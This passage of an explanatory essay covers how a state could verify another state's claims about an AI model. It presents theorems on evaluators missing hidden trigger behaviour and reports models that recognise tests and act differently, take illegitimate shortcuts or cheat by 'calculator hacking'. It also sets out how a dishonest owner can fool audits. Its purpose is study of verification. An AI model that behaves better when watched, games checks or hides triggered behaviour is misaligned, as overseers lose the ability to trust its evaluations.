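The first theorem is about a passive evaluator, who draws questions at random from the test distribution and tries to estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method the evaluator uses, its expected error on either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof starts from the probability that none of the questions turns the switch on, which is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case, the evaluator's records look the same for both models, and the evaluator can do no better than guess which one it has. The true risks differ by at least δL, so a wrong guess leads to an error of at least δL/2, and a guess is wrong half the time. When mε is at most 1/6, the bound is at least 5δL/24.

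Suppose the switch turns on for one test question in a million but for 10% of real requests, and the model always gives forbidden help when it is on. If B asks 100,000 questions, it will see no failures about 90% of the time. B will then conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. This is correct for the test distribution, but the rate in real use is 10%, a thousand times A's limit. By the theorem, the expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points.

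A passive evaluator needs about ln(20)/ε questions to have a 95% chance of turning the switch on at least once. This is the rule of three again. For ε = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that the evaluator needs 2,996 questions for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

Another theorem covers adaptive evaluators, who can choose any question they like in light of earlier answers. Here Srivastava chooses the inputs that turn the switch on with a random hash function, so that every new question has the same probability ε of success however cleverly the evaluator picks it. The worst-case expected error is then at least

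(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8.

This bound is much weaker than the passive one, at about 2 in 10 million with the numbers above. It contains ε where the passive bound has δ, because inputs scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. So the theorem doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator will miss a context that is common in use. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a car has problems in snow can test it in snow.

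Srivastava restores the large gap by assuming that the evaluator has limited computing power. The construction uses trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can produce inputs that turn the switch on every time, so δ = 1. An efficient evaluator without the key can't tell the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing. The result requires that the evaluator can't compute the function itself, which is plausible when the weights are secret. The result matters to State B if B worries that A has kept a dangerous capability for its own use, but it matters less for ordinary users, who don't have the key.

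The last theorem gives the evaluator a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal values and reports whether the switch is on. The quality of the probe, γ, is the probability that it correctly reports "on" plus the probability that it correctly reports "off", minus 1. To estimate the risk in real use to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have

18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

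samples from real use, and the same number from testing. With a perfect probe, a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 39,460 of each. The formula doesn't contain ε, so the number stays the same however rare the context is in testing. If the switch turned on for one test question in a billion, an evaluator without a probe would need about three billion test questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

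Little of this saving comes from the probe, though. The theorem assumes that the evaluator has samples from real use, which the passive evaluator didn't have. If B could put real users' requests to the model and judge the answers, Hoeffding's inequality would give the same margin and confidence with 738 requests and no probe. A probe might still help B search for inputs that turn the switch on, but the theorem doesn't cover that use.

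### Whether real models behave differently in tests

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds don't imply typical models have such a switch. But conversations that don't look like tests are, almost by definition, rare in testing and common in use, so a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would fit the theory quite well.

Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores may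 overstate how well models recognize tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. They also don't show whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test had a large effect, which went in the opposite direction when the stated purpose was wrong.

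Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes an experiment with a task that offered the model an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

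Anthropic reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's safety report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

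Models can do worse or better in tests than in use, so B can't correct its results by a standard factor. If they do worse in tests, B's estimate of the failure rate is too high, which is unfair to A but safe for B. If they do better, the estimate is too low.

A model can recognise a test only if the test questions differ from real ones. A fixed model given the same words in the same setting has the same probability of giving each answer, whoever sent them. The best way to prevent recognition is therefore to take the test questions from real use.

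In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Overall they were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

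One error was much larger. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. A verifier who applied A's limit of 10 per 100,000 to this behaviour would have approved a model with more than three times the permitted rate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

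Small differences between the test distribution and the real one matter a lot for rare failures. Srivastava's analysis shows that if the two disagree by up to τ about the probability of any event, the estimated risk can be off by τL in addition to the sampling error. In the worst case, B would need τ well below one in 10,000 to check a limit of one in 10,000. B would also need real conversations, which A holds and may not want to share. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

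### Whether it is the same model

Taken literally, the identity claim is about the weights, and B can't verify it from answers. Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, produces a different file that computes the same function, so the two files give the same answers to every question.

B can still test whether two models' answers come from the same distribution. Let t be the total variation distance between their answers to a random question, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give any set of outcomes. One of Srivastava's lemmas implies that after m independent questions, the two error rates of any test add up to at least (1 − t)ᵐ. To get both down to 5%, B needs at least about 2.3/t questions. If A had fine-tuned the model so that only one answer in a million changed, B would need at least about 2.3 million random questions to detect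 the change that reliably. B would need fewer if it could guess which subjects the change affected.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service under audit, and requires only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes ranking the answers instead. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks them. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

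Verification is difficult in practice because honest services run the same model with different degrees of randomness, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for this variation. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that still stand out. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%.

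The next table shows the probability that this test, in which the auditor asks 200 questions, detects a service that secretly sends 10% of requests to another model. Qwen and Gemma are families of models with public weights.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
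| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test works very well on unrelated models but badly on closely related ones. This is a problem for State B, because a fine-tuned version of the tested model is the substitute it has most reason to worry about. However, if A replaced the model for every request, the sample would contain ten times as many answers from the substitute, and detection should be easier.

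State B can't use this test anyway, because scoring the answers requires the claimed model's weights. B could run the two-sample test by saving the answers from its original test and comparing them with later ones. But *API-TAIL* set both older tests to tolerate the same honest differences, and neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The two-sample test also failed to detect a 25% substitution in a separate check with more answers per prompt.

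An agreement could make the comparison easier by fixing the settings under which A runs the model, so that B has fewer honest differences to allow for. It could also fix the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking a model's outputs, points out that a shared seed makes the answer almost fully predictable, which makes it much harder for a substitute model to pass. But B can't work out the expected answer itself, because that requires running the tested model with the same seed, and only A has the weights.

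## What changes when the owner controls the answers

State A runs the servers that answer State B's questions. It knows who is asking and what the test is for, so it may answer B differently than it answers everyone else.

Most of the theory about this problem comes from fairness audits of online platforms. There, a regulator might check whether a lender's model approves men and women at similar rates. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap:

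gap = Pr[model approves | woman] − Pr[model approves | man].

The platform often controls both the model and the interface through which the regulator examines it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed what those searches would find, which spared it the cost of checking all its advertisements.

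Much of this theory carries over to States A and B, because the fairness gap and A's behaviour claim both describe frequencies under some distribution, and arguments about who controls the channel don't depend on what the model decides. But platforms have users who see the real decisions, while A's model may have no users outside A's government. Fairness auditors also usually look for gaps of several percentage points, while A's limit is one failure in 10,000 requests.

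A dishonest owner can hide a low rate of violations by altering only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that two altered answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness in an audit of 400 questions split equally between two groups. If A's model gave forbidden help on one request in 1,000, ten times the limit, B should expect about 30 failures among 30,000 answers, and A could hide them all by changing only those answers.

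### One channel, controlled by the owner

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with only one source of answers can't detect this. Applied to A and B, their argument has four premises:

- Everything B learns about the model's behaviour comes through one channel.
- A controls that channel and can tell B's questions from other people's.
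- A knows what B is measuring and which results would pass.
- Some set of answers to B's questions would pass.

Suppose A's real model breaks the limit, but the channel returns the answers that a compliant model would give. B's record is then the same as it would be if A were honest. B's decision depends only on the record, so if B accepts a compliant model with probability 1 − α, it accepts this one with the same probability. B's false rejection and false acceptance rates therefore add up to at least 1, and B could do equally well by ignoring the answers and tossing a coin.

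The argument holds however many questions B asks, because every answer comes through the same channel. If the answers pass, B has verified the channel but not the model behind it.

If the last premise is false, B is no better off, because even an honest owner would fail. B would benefit from making any of the other three premises false, because the argument would then no longer hold.

### A second source of answers

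Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit channel with a source that the owner can't tailor to the auditor, such as the service that the public uses. If the two should always give the same answer, a single mismatch shows that the owner is manipulating the audit answers. Usually, though, the two also differ for innocent reasons, such as recording different details about each person.

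Let p be the probability that the two sources match when the owner is honest, and γ the share of answers that a dishonest owner alters. A comparison then produces a mismatch with probability

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

An honest owner produces mismatches at the rate 1 − p, so the alteration adds γ(2p − 1) to that rate. This increase shrinks as the sources become harder to match, and it is zero when p is one half. The auditor accuses the owner only if the number of mismatches exceeds the 95th percentile for an honest owner.

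One test of this used a model that predicted people's incomes. The model gave women favourable answers at only 24% of the rate for men, and the auditor required 80%. Once the simulated owner had altered about 32% of the unfavourable answers to women, the answers in the audit channel passed. When the sources being compared matched 94.2% of the time, an auditor who used 127 of its 750 questions for comparisons caught the alteration 70% of the time. An auditor who used about 340 always caught it.

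The auditor has to estimate the match rate p from evidence that the owner didn't supply. An owner who could set p would declare a value low enough to explain every mismatch, and the test would then flag a dishonest owner no more often than an honest one.

If A sells access to its model, B can get independent answers through ordinary accounts or from customers in other countries, as long as A can't recognise those accounts. These answers should expose a crude substitution, in which the audited model answers many questions differently from the public one.

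However, a second source saves B very little work when failures are rare. Suppose the two channels differ only when the real model gives forbidden help, which happens once in 10,000 requests. B would need about 30,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. But with 30,000 trustworthy answers, B could check the behaviour claim directly, without the official channel.

An auditor can also use examples with known correct answers as outside evidence. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who becomes suspicious if the platform makes too many errors on such examples. This can work because a platform that hides unfairness by changing its answers usually makes them less accurate. The paper proves that this method never works if the platform knows the auditor's standard, because the platform can then choose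 answers that look both fair and accurate.

Keeping the examples private helps only partly. In experiments on employment records and photographs of faces, simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of questions to 5,000 reduced the amount a platform could hide to zero in only one of four settings. In that setting, the task was to recognise a smile, and honest models made few errors.

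In a special case of the theorem, where the reference answers show no unfairness, the auditor has no chance of detecting the alteration. State B has a similar problem, because the correct response to a forbidden request is a refusal. Answers that A changed to hide its failures would agree perfectly with B's reference answers.

Using several auditors also doesn't provide several sources if all their questions go through A's channel. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that some auditors work for the owner. The auditors keep their questions private and share only the number of questions and favourable answers for each group. When the counts were simply added up, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones could make a biased language model look fair.

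The defence proposed by Biswas and colleagues limits how many questions each auditor contributes per round, and gives less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, models with a large or moderate gap never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit remained harder to judge. Treaty partners who suspect that one member is helping A could use such a scheme. But it offers no protection against A itself, because Biswas and colleagues assume that the owner answers audit questions like ordinary traffic.

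### Holding the owner to its past answers

Some researchers study a less powerful owner, who answers honestly during the audit but may replace the model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced manipulation-proof auditing for this case. The new model must give the same answers as the old one to every question the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again. The auditor also knows the class of models the owner chooses from.

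After each answer, the auditor discards every model in the class that would have answered differently. Let V be the set of models that remain, and μ(h) the quantity under audit, such as the demographic parity gap, for a model h. The diameter of V is the largest difference in this quantity between any two of its members:

diameter(V) = max |μ(h) − μ(h′)|, for h and h′ in V.

If the diameter is small, the audit result stays roughly correct whichever of these models the owner switches to. An auditor who reports the midpoint of the possible values is wrong by at most half the diameter.

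Some classes require only a few questions. For Agarwal's threshold systems, where μ is the share of inputs between 0 and 1 that produce a 1, ten midpoint questions bring the diameter below 0.001.

In a more flexible class of models, the owner may still be able to change the approval rate substantially after an accurate audit. Yan and Zhang describe a group of people to whom the models in the class can assign any pattern of answers. An auditor who checks a random half of the group can estimate the approval rate accurately, but the owner can still change the answers for the other half, which can move the rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

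Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out the diameter when the owner can choose any function at all:

diameter = 2 − (c₁ + c₀),

where c₁ and c₀ are the shares of the two groups that the audit covered. The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a diameter of 2 means that the audit hasn't constrained the owner. An audit that covers 10% of each group leaves a diameter of 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor checked in each group but not on which people, so no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling.

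They also proved a weaker version for models that can fit any answers on a limited number of examples and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. In experiments with four model families on three datasets, the diameter generally grew with the models' capacity to fit arbitrary answers. It came close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets. Simple linear models on the larger datasets left the owner little room to manipulate the answers.

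Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. In their 2025 work on reference answers, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the owner knowing what the auditor expects, so evidence the auditor keeps private may still help. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner who declares in advance which class of models it may switch to. They prove that the auditor can find a model in that class with the right gap, to within any chosen error ε, if and only if the class's SP dimension, a measure of its flexibility, is finite. The number of answers the auditor needs grows at least in proportion to SP/ε².

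Real networks have a finite number of weights, so the impossibility result for unlimited classes becomes a question of how much work the audit takes. For a language model with 100 billion weights, that could still be far too much. The result also assumes honest answers during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) allows for altered answers, but only if the chance of alteration stays below one half. When State A controls the channel, it can alter answers more often than that.

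Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, published in August, calculated how much an owner with unlimited choice can change after passing an audit. Let b be the number of questions, s the size of the larger group, and N the number of people for whom a changed answer would widen the gap. Then even the best choice of questions leaves the owner able to increase the gap by at least

(N − b)/s,

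or by zero if b is larger than N. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size.

Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Approving any of the 200 rejected men or rejecting any of the 250 approved women would widen the gap, so N is 450. After an audit of 100 people, the owner can still widen the gap by (450 − 100)/500, or 70 points, to 80 points. Each further question reduces the possible gap by only 0.2 points, and the auditor needs 450 questions in total to prevent any widening.

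The auditor does worse if the sample must also be representative. If it has to contain equal numbers of men and women and reproduce the original gap to within 5 points, only about 57 of the 100 questions block a harmful change. The owner can then add 78.5 points to the gap.

Real models had much less freedom in experiments. Logistic regression and a small neural network both shifted the gap by less than the bound for an unlimited owner. On one dataset of criminal defendants, logistic regression could barely shift the gap once the audit included more than about 50 people. Language models are far more flexible than either of these models.

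In the worst case, B's records constrain A very little. Thirty thousand saved answers cover a negligible share of all possible prompts, and a replacement model could behave differently on all the rest. B would also have trouble checking the saved answers unless the agreement fixed the random seed. A cryptographic commitment would tie A to one set of weights if A also had to prove that its answers came from those weights.

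### Questions the owner cannot pick out

Oblivious audits are designed to remove a different premise of the single-source argument, that the owner knows which answers the auditor will use. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026, the owner and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate questions. The owner answers all of them and sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents the owner from changing them later. The auditor then secretly selects a sample and reads only those answers.

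The auditor reads the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. It sends an encrypted request, and the owner's computer combines this with the whole database and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. With a one-gigabyte database, each retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds. The owner reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which should matter to A if it worries about distillation.

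The owner can still falsify answers before it sends the digest. To catch this, the auditor includes some canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows from another source. The probability of detecting a falsification is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where

- n is the number of answers the owner has to prepare,
- m is the number of those that it falsifies,
- k is the number of canaries, and
- q is the probability that a canary looks like any other question to the owner.

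The quantity n is the size of the audit sample in an ordinary audit, but the size of the whole candidate set in an oblivious audit.

One of their examples uses a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with a gap of 16.4 percentage points between racial groups. The owner wants to hide half of the gap, and the auditor has 50 canaries with q = 0.8. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, the owner has to falsify 39 answers. The auditor detects this with probability

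1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)⁵⁰ ≈ 68%.

In the oblivious audit, the owner has to prepare 2,778 answers and doesn't know which 1,389 the auditor will read. The researchers assume that it removes the whole gap to be safe, which takes 156 falsified answers. The probability of detection rises to

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 156/2,778)⁵⁰ ≈ 90%.

All of this improvement comes from the owner's caution. The theorem gives enough changes for the owner to pass with high probability, but an owner willing to take more risk could make fewer. Hiding exactly half of the gap across the candidate set would take about 78 changes, the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would again catch the owner 68% of the time. But the owner would also fail the fairness test about half the time, because the gap in a random sample is as likely to be above the limit as below it.

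Detection is much harder when the owner needs to falsify only a few answers. In another example, about hate speech in different languages, 50 canaries raise the probability of detection from 1.5% in an ordinary audit to just 2.8% in an oblivious one.

In a case that looks more like State B's, the real failure rate is one in 1,000 and A hides every failure. Fifty canaries with q = 0.8 would detect the hiding only about 4% of the time, and B would need about 3,700 for a 95% chance. B must know the model's true answers to all of them, so it would probably have seen a few failures already.

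Both sides also know the candidate set, so an owner could behave well on those questions and badly on others. Godinot and colleagues suggest a stronger protocol that runs the model on encrypted questions, with no shared list, but they think this currently takes too much computation for most uses.

### What a state could supply

A regulator can often order a platform to cooperate, and the platform's users provide evidence from outside the audit. State B has to negotiate for A's cooperation and may have no such users to turn to.

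| Remedy | What it assumes | Could State B supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Second source of answers | A can't tailor these answers to B, and B can estimate honest mismatches without A's help | Yes, if A sells access to the model; probably not if A uses it only internally |
| Private reference answers | A doesn't know them, and hiding failures makes A's answers less accurate | Yes for tests of accuracy, but not for refusals |
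| Consistency with past answers | A answers honestly during the audit, and the replacement comes from a limited, known class | B can save the answers and ask again, but can't confirm the class from answers alone |
| Oblivious audit | A accepts the protocol, the candidate questions represent real use, and B has canaries | A treaty could require the protocol, but the canaries need an independent source |
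| Several auditors | Most are honest, and A treats their questions like ordinary traffic | Treaty partners could supply the auditors, but not A's equal treatment |

How much B can verify therefore depends heavily on how A uses the model. If A sells it abroad, B can buy access through accounts that A doesn't connect with the audit and test the public version. B would still learn nothing about a separate version that A kept for its own ministries. If the model never leaves A's government, B has no independent answers to compare and no canaries, so A would have to give B some proof that the answers came from a particular set of weights.

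## How an untrusted owner's help can be used: interactive proofs

Interactive proofs let State B use the work of State A's computers and staff without trusting it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff published the formal definition in 1985. The verifier may toss coins that the prover can't predict, but its running time must grow at most polynomially with the length of the prover's statement. The completeness and soundness errors may each be at most 1/3, and soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The exact limit of 1/3 doesn't matter, because repeating the protocol 101 times and taking the majority result brings both error rates below one in a thousand.

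According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the coins and the conversation are powerful only together. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation, so the method can do no more than a short written proof. Many researchers suspect that coins without a conversation also add nothing.

### Catching a false sum

The sumcheck protocol shows why random questions are so effective. Suppose a prover claims that the four values of

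g(x, y) = x + 2xy,

with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 110 counts as 9.

1. The prover adds up g over the two values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that the results add up to the claimed sum: 0 + 4 = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 as a challenge, here 5. Since 4 × 5 = 20, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
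3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20.
4. The verifier picks another challenge, here 7, and gets 5 + 70 = 75 from the prover's formula. It then computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 itself, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because 0 + 4 isn't 5, so it has to send another line, such as 5X. That line passes the check but agrees with 4X only at X = 0. The challenge 5 gives 25 where the true value is 20, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might send 5 + 15Y, which passes because 5 + 20 = 25. The challenge 7 then gives 110, which is 9 modulo 101, and the verifier rejects because g(5, 7) is 75.

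The lie survives only if a challenge happens to fall where a false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so this has a probability of at most 1/101 in each round, and at most 2/101 overall, or about 2%. For m variables, none of them raised to a power above d, and a prime p in place of 101, MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the error bound

md/p.

With 300 variables, none squared, and a prime near 2¹²⁸, the bound is below one in 10³⁶. The sum has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 300 challenges and one evaluation of g.

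The verifier must keep each challenge secret until the prover has committed to a formula. If the prover knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 23 + 60X. This passes the check because 23 + 83 = 106, which counts as 5. At X = 5 the formula gives 323, which counts as 20, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on.

### Universal claims and the exponential prover

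In 1990 Adi Shamir used the sumcheck protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The universal claim that a known network has no bad input belongs to PSPACE, because a computer can try the inputs one at a time and reuse the same memory. So an untrusted prover can convince B that the claim is true, which no practical number of test questions could do.

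The networks built from 3-SAT puzzles show how this works. The condition "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1" becomes the polynomial

1 − (1 − x₁) x₂ (1 − x₃),

which is 1 for inputs that satisfy the condition and 0 for those that break it. The product of the polynomials for all the conditions is 1 only for inputs that satisfy the whole list, so its sum over all inputs counts the bad inputs. The universal claim is true exactly when this sum is 0, and the sumcheck protocol can verify that, using a prime above 2³⁰⁰ so that a large count can't pass for 0. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states the error bound as the sum of each variable's highest power, divided by the prime. For 1,200 conditions with three variables each, that is at most 3,600/2³⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁸⁶. A laptop could do B's share of the work.

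A has to do much more work. To compute its first message directly, A must sum over half of the 2³⁰⁰ inputs. According to MIT's notes, Shamir's prover takes time at least 2 to the power S log S for a computation that uses an amount S of memory, and a prover that could do this much work could instead try every input.

A cleverer protocol is unlikely to make the honest prover fast for every network, because B could then run the prover and the verifier together and have a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem. This doesn't rule out a fast prover for a network that A trained to be easy to verify. The theorem also requires B to know the network, since B has to evaluate the polynomial itself at the end.

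### Proofs about computations that somebody has run

The prover does far less work when the statement is about a computation it has already carried out, such as "these weights, given this prompt and this random seed, produce this answer". In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for such statements, known as GKR. It starts from the claimed output and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer of the computation into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input remains. The prover's work grows polynomially with the size of the computation. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of operations per layer. This suits neural networks, which do a huge number of multiplications in relatively few layers.

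The weights are part of the input here, so B would need either the weights or a commitment to them. Another problem is that classical protocols check exact equations, while models compute with rounded numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends sumcheck to sums that are only approximately right. Its verifier becomes less likely to catch a false claim as the claim's error approaches the rounding error that the verifier tolerates.

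These proofs also have trouble with steps that nobody can write down as a computation, such as an expert's verdict on whether an answer is harmful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no interactive proof can efficiently verify every computation that consults an outside source of this kind. If the result depends on every verdict from the expert, the verifier has to check them all.

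Chen and her co-authors avoid this problem for computations that are robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a share ε of the verdicts is wrong. The verifier then needs to consult the expert only about 1/ε times, provided the prover's computing power is limited. They suggest making a computation robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. B's test, which allows no failures in 30,000 answers, is about as far from robust as possible, since a single changed verdict reverses the result.

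Another approach is to train the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies provers and verifiers that are both neural networks and learn to question and answer each other, for example about whether a piece of code matches a description in ordinary language. This approach needs no formal statement, but it weakens the guarantee, because training exposes the verifier to only some of the ways a prover could cheat.

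### Whether a model is close to the best possible

A proof that training ran as promised doesn't show that the resulting model is good. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues note that the data may have been skewed, or training may have got stuck on a poor solution. They propose verifying the quality of the result instead, and call this PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning.

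Like Shafer's buyer, the verifier wants to know whether a model h from some class satisfies

error(h) ≤ (lowest error in the class) + ε.

The verifier can estimate the left side from a small number of labelled examples. The lowest error in the class is harder to estimate because it depends on models the verifier has never seen.

A prover can sometimes supply evidence about those models. Suppose they are threshold systems, which output 1 when a number x exceeds θ, and the prover points out that 10% of all examples have x below 0.4 and the label 1, while another 10% have x above 0.6 and the label 0. A threshold below 0.6 gets the high examples wrong, and one above 0.4 gets the low examples wrong, so every threshold makes at least 10% errors. A model with 12% errors is therefore within two percentage points of the best. The verifier only has to confirm the two 10% figures, which takes a fixed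 number of examples.

The general results use the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Learning takes about d/ε² examples. Goldwasser and her co-authors found a class, made of d thresholds side by side, that can be verified with only about √d examples at a fixed accuracy, although their guarantee allowed up to twice the lowest error. The prover describes how the examples are distributed over roughly d cells, and the verifier tests the whole description at once instead of measuring each cell. Such a test can count how often two examples fall into the same cell. With d equally likely cells, such pairs start to appear after about √d examples.

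Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a similar class. They also proved that no class allows a larger reduction in examples, because the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε². For d = 1,000,000, this limits the reduction to a factor of about a thousand.

For some classes, verification takes almost as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and her co-authors construct one in which every function labels half of the inputs 0, while the true label is always 1. The best function is the one that labels the least frequent inputs 0. The verifier needs so many examples because it has to learn a good deal about how often different inputs occur to confirm that a function is the best.

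The prover's computing power also matters. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power and each input has one fixed label. Like IP = PSPACE, this result is of little use in practice because real provers have limited computing power.

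PAC verification is more useful to a buyer than to State B, which doesn't care whether A could have trained a better model. The classes with known protocols, such as unions of intervals and circuits with few layers, are also much simpler than language models. Mutreja and Shafer offer a more practical definition, in which the model only has to do about as well as a named training algorithm would on average. Their protocols cover algorithms that learn from certain limited kinds of statistics.

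### Checking a failure rate with the owner's help

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies claims about rates, such as State B's behaviour claim. A rate here is the share of requests from a distribution D for which the request and the model's answer satisfy a fixed rule, such as "the answer is wrong" or "the answer is harmful". Comparing the rates for two groups, as fairness audits do, takes four such claims.

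Suppose A claims that its model gives forbidden help on 20% of attempts to obtain it. B wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 20% and reject it if the true rate is more than two points away. In between, B may do either. The tolerance gap g is the difference between these two limits, here 0.01.

Couteau and colleagues count the cost of collecting a request separately from the cost of evaluating an answer, which means running the model and judging what it produces. Evaluation is often the expensive part, especially if it needs an expert. A simple protocol moves most of it to A:

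1. B collects a large sample of real requests and sends them to A.
2. A runs the model on all of them, judges the answers and returns the list of verdicts.
3. B rejects if the failure rate on the list is too far from the rate A claimed.
4. B picks some of the requests at random, evaluates those answers itself, and rejects if any verdict is wrong.

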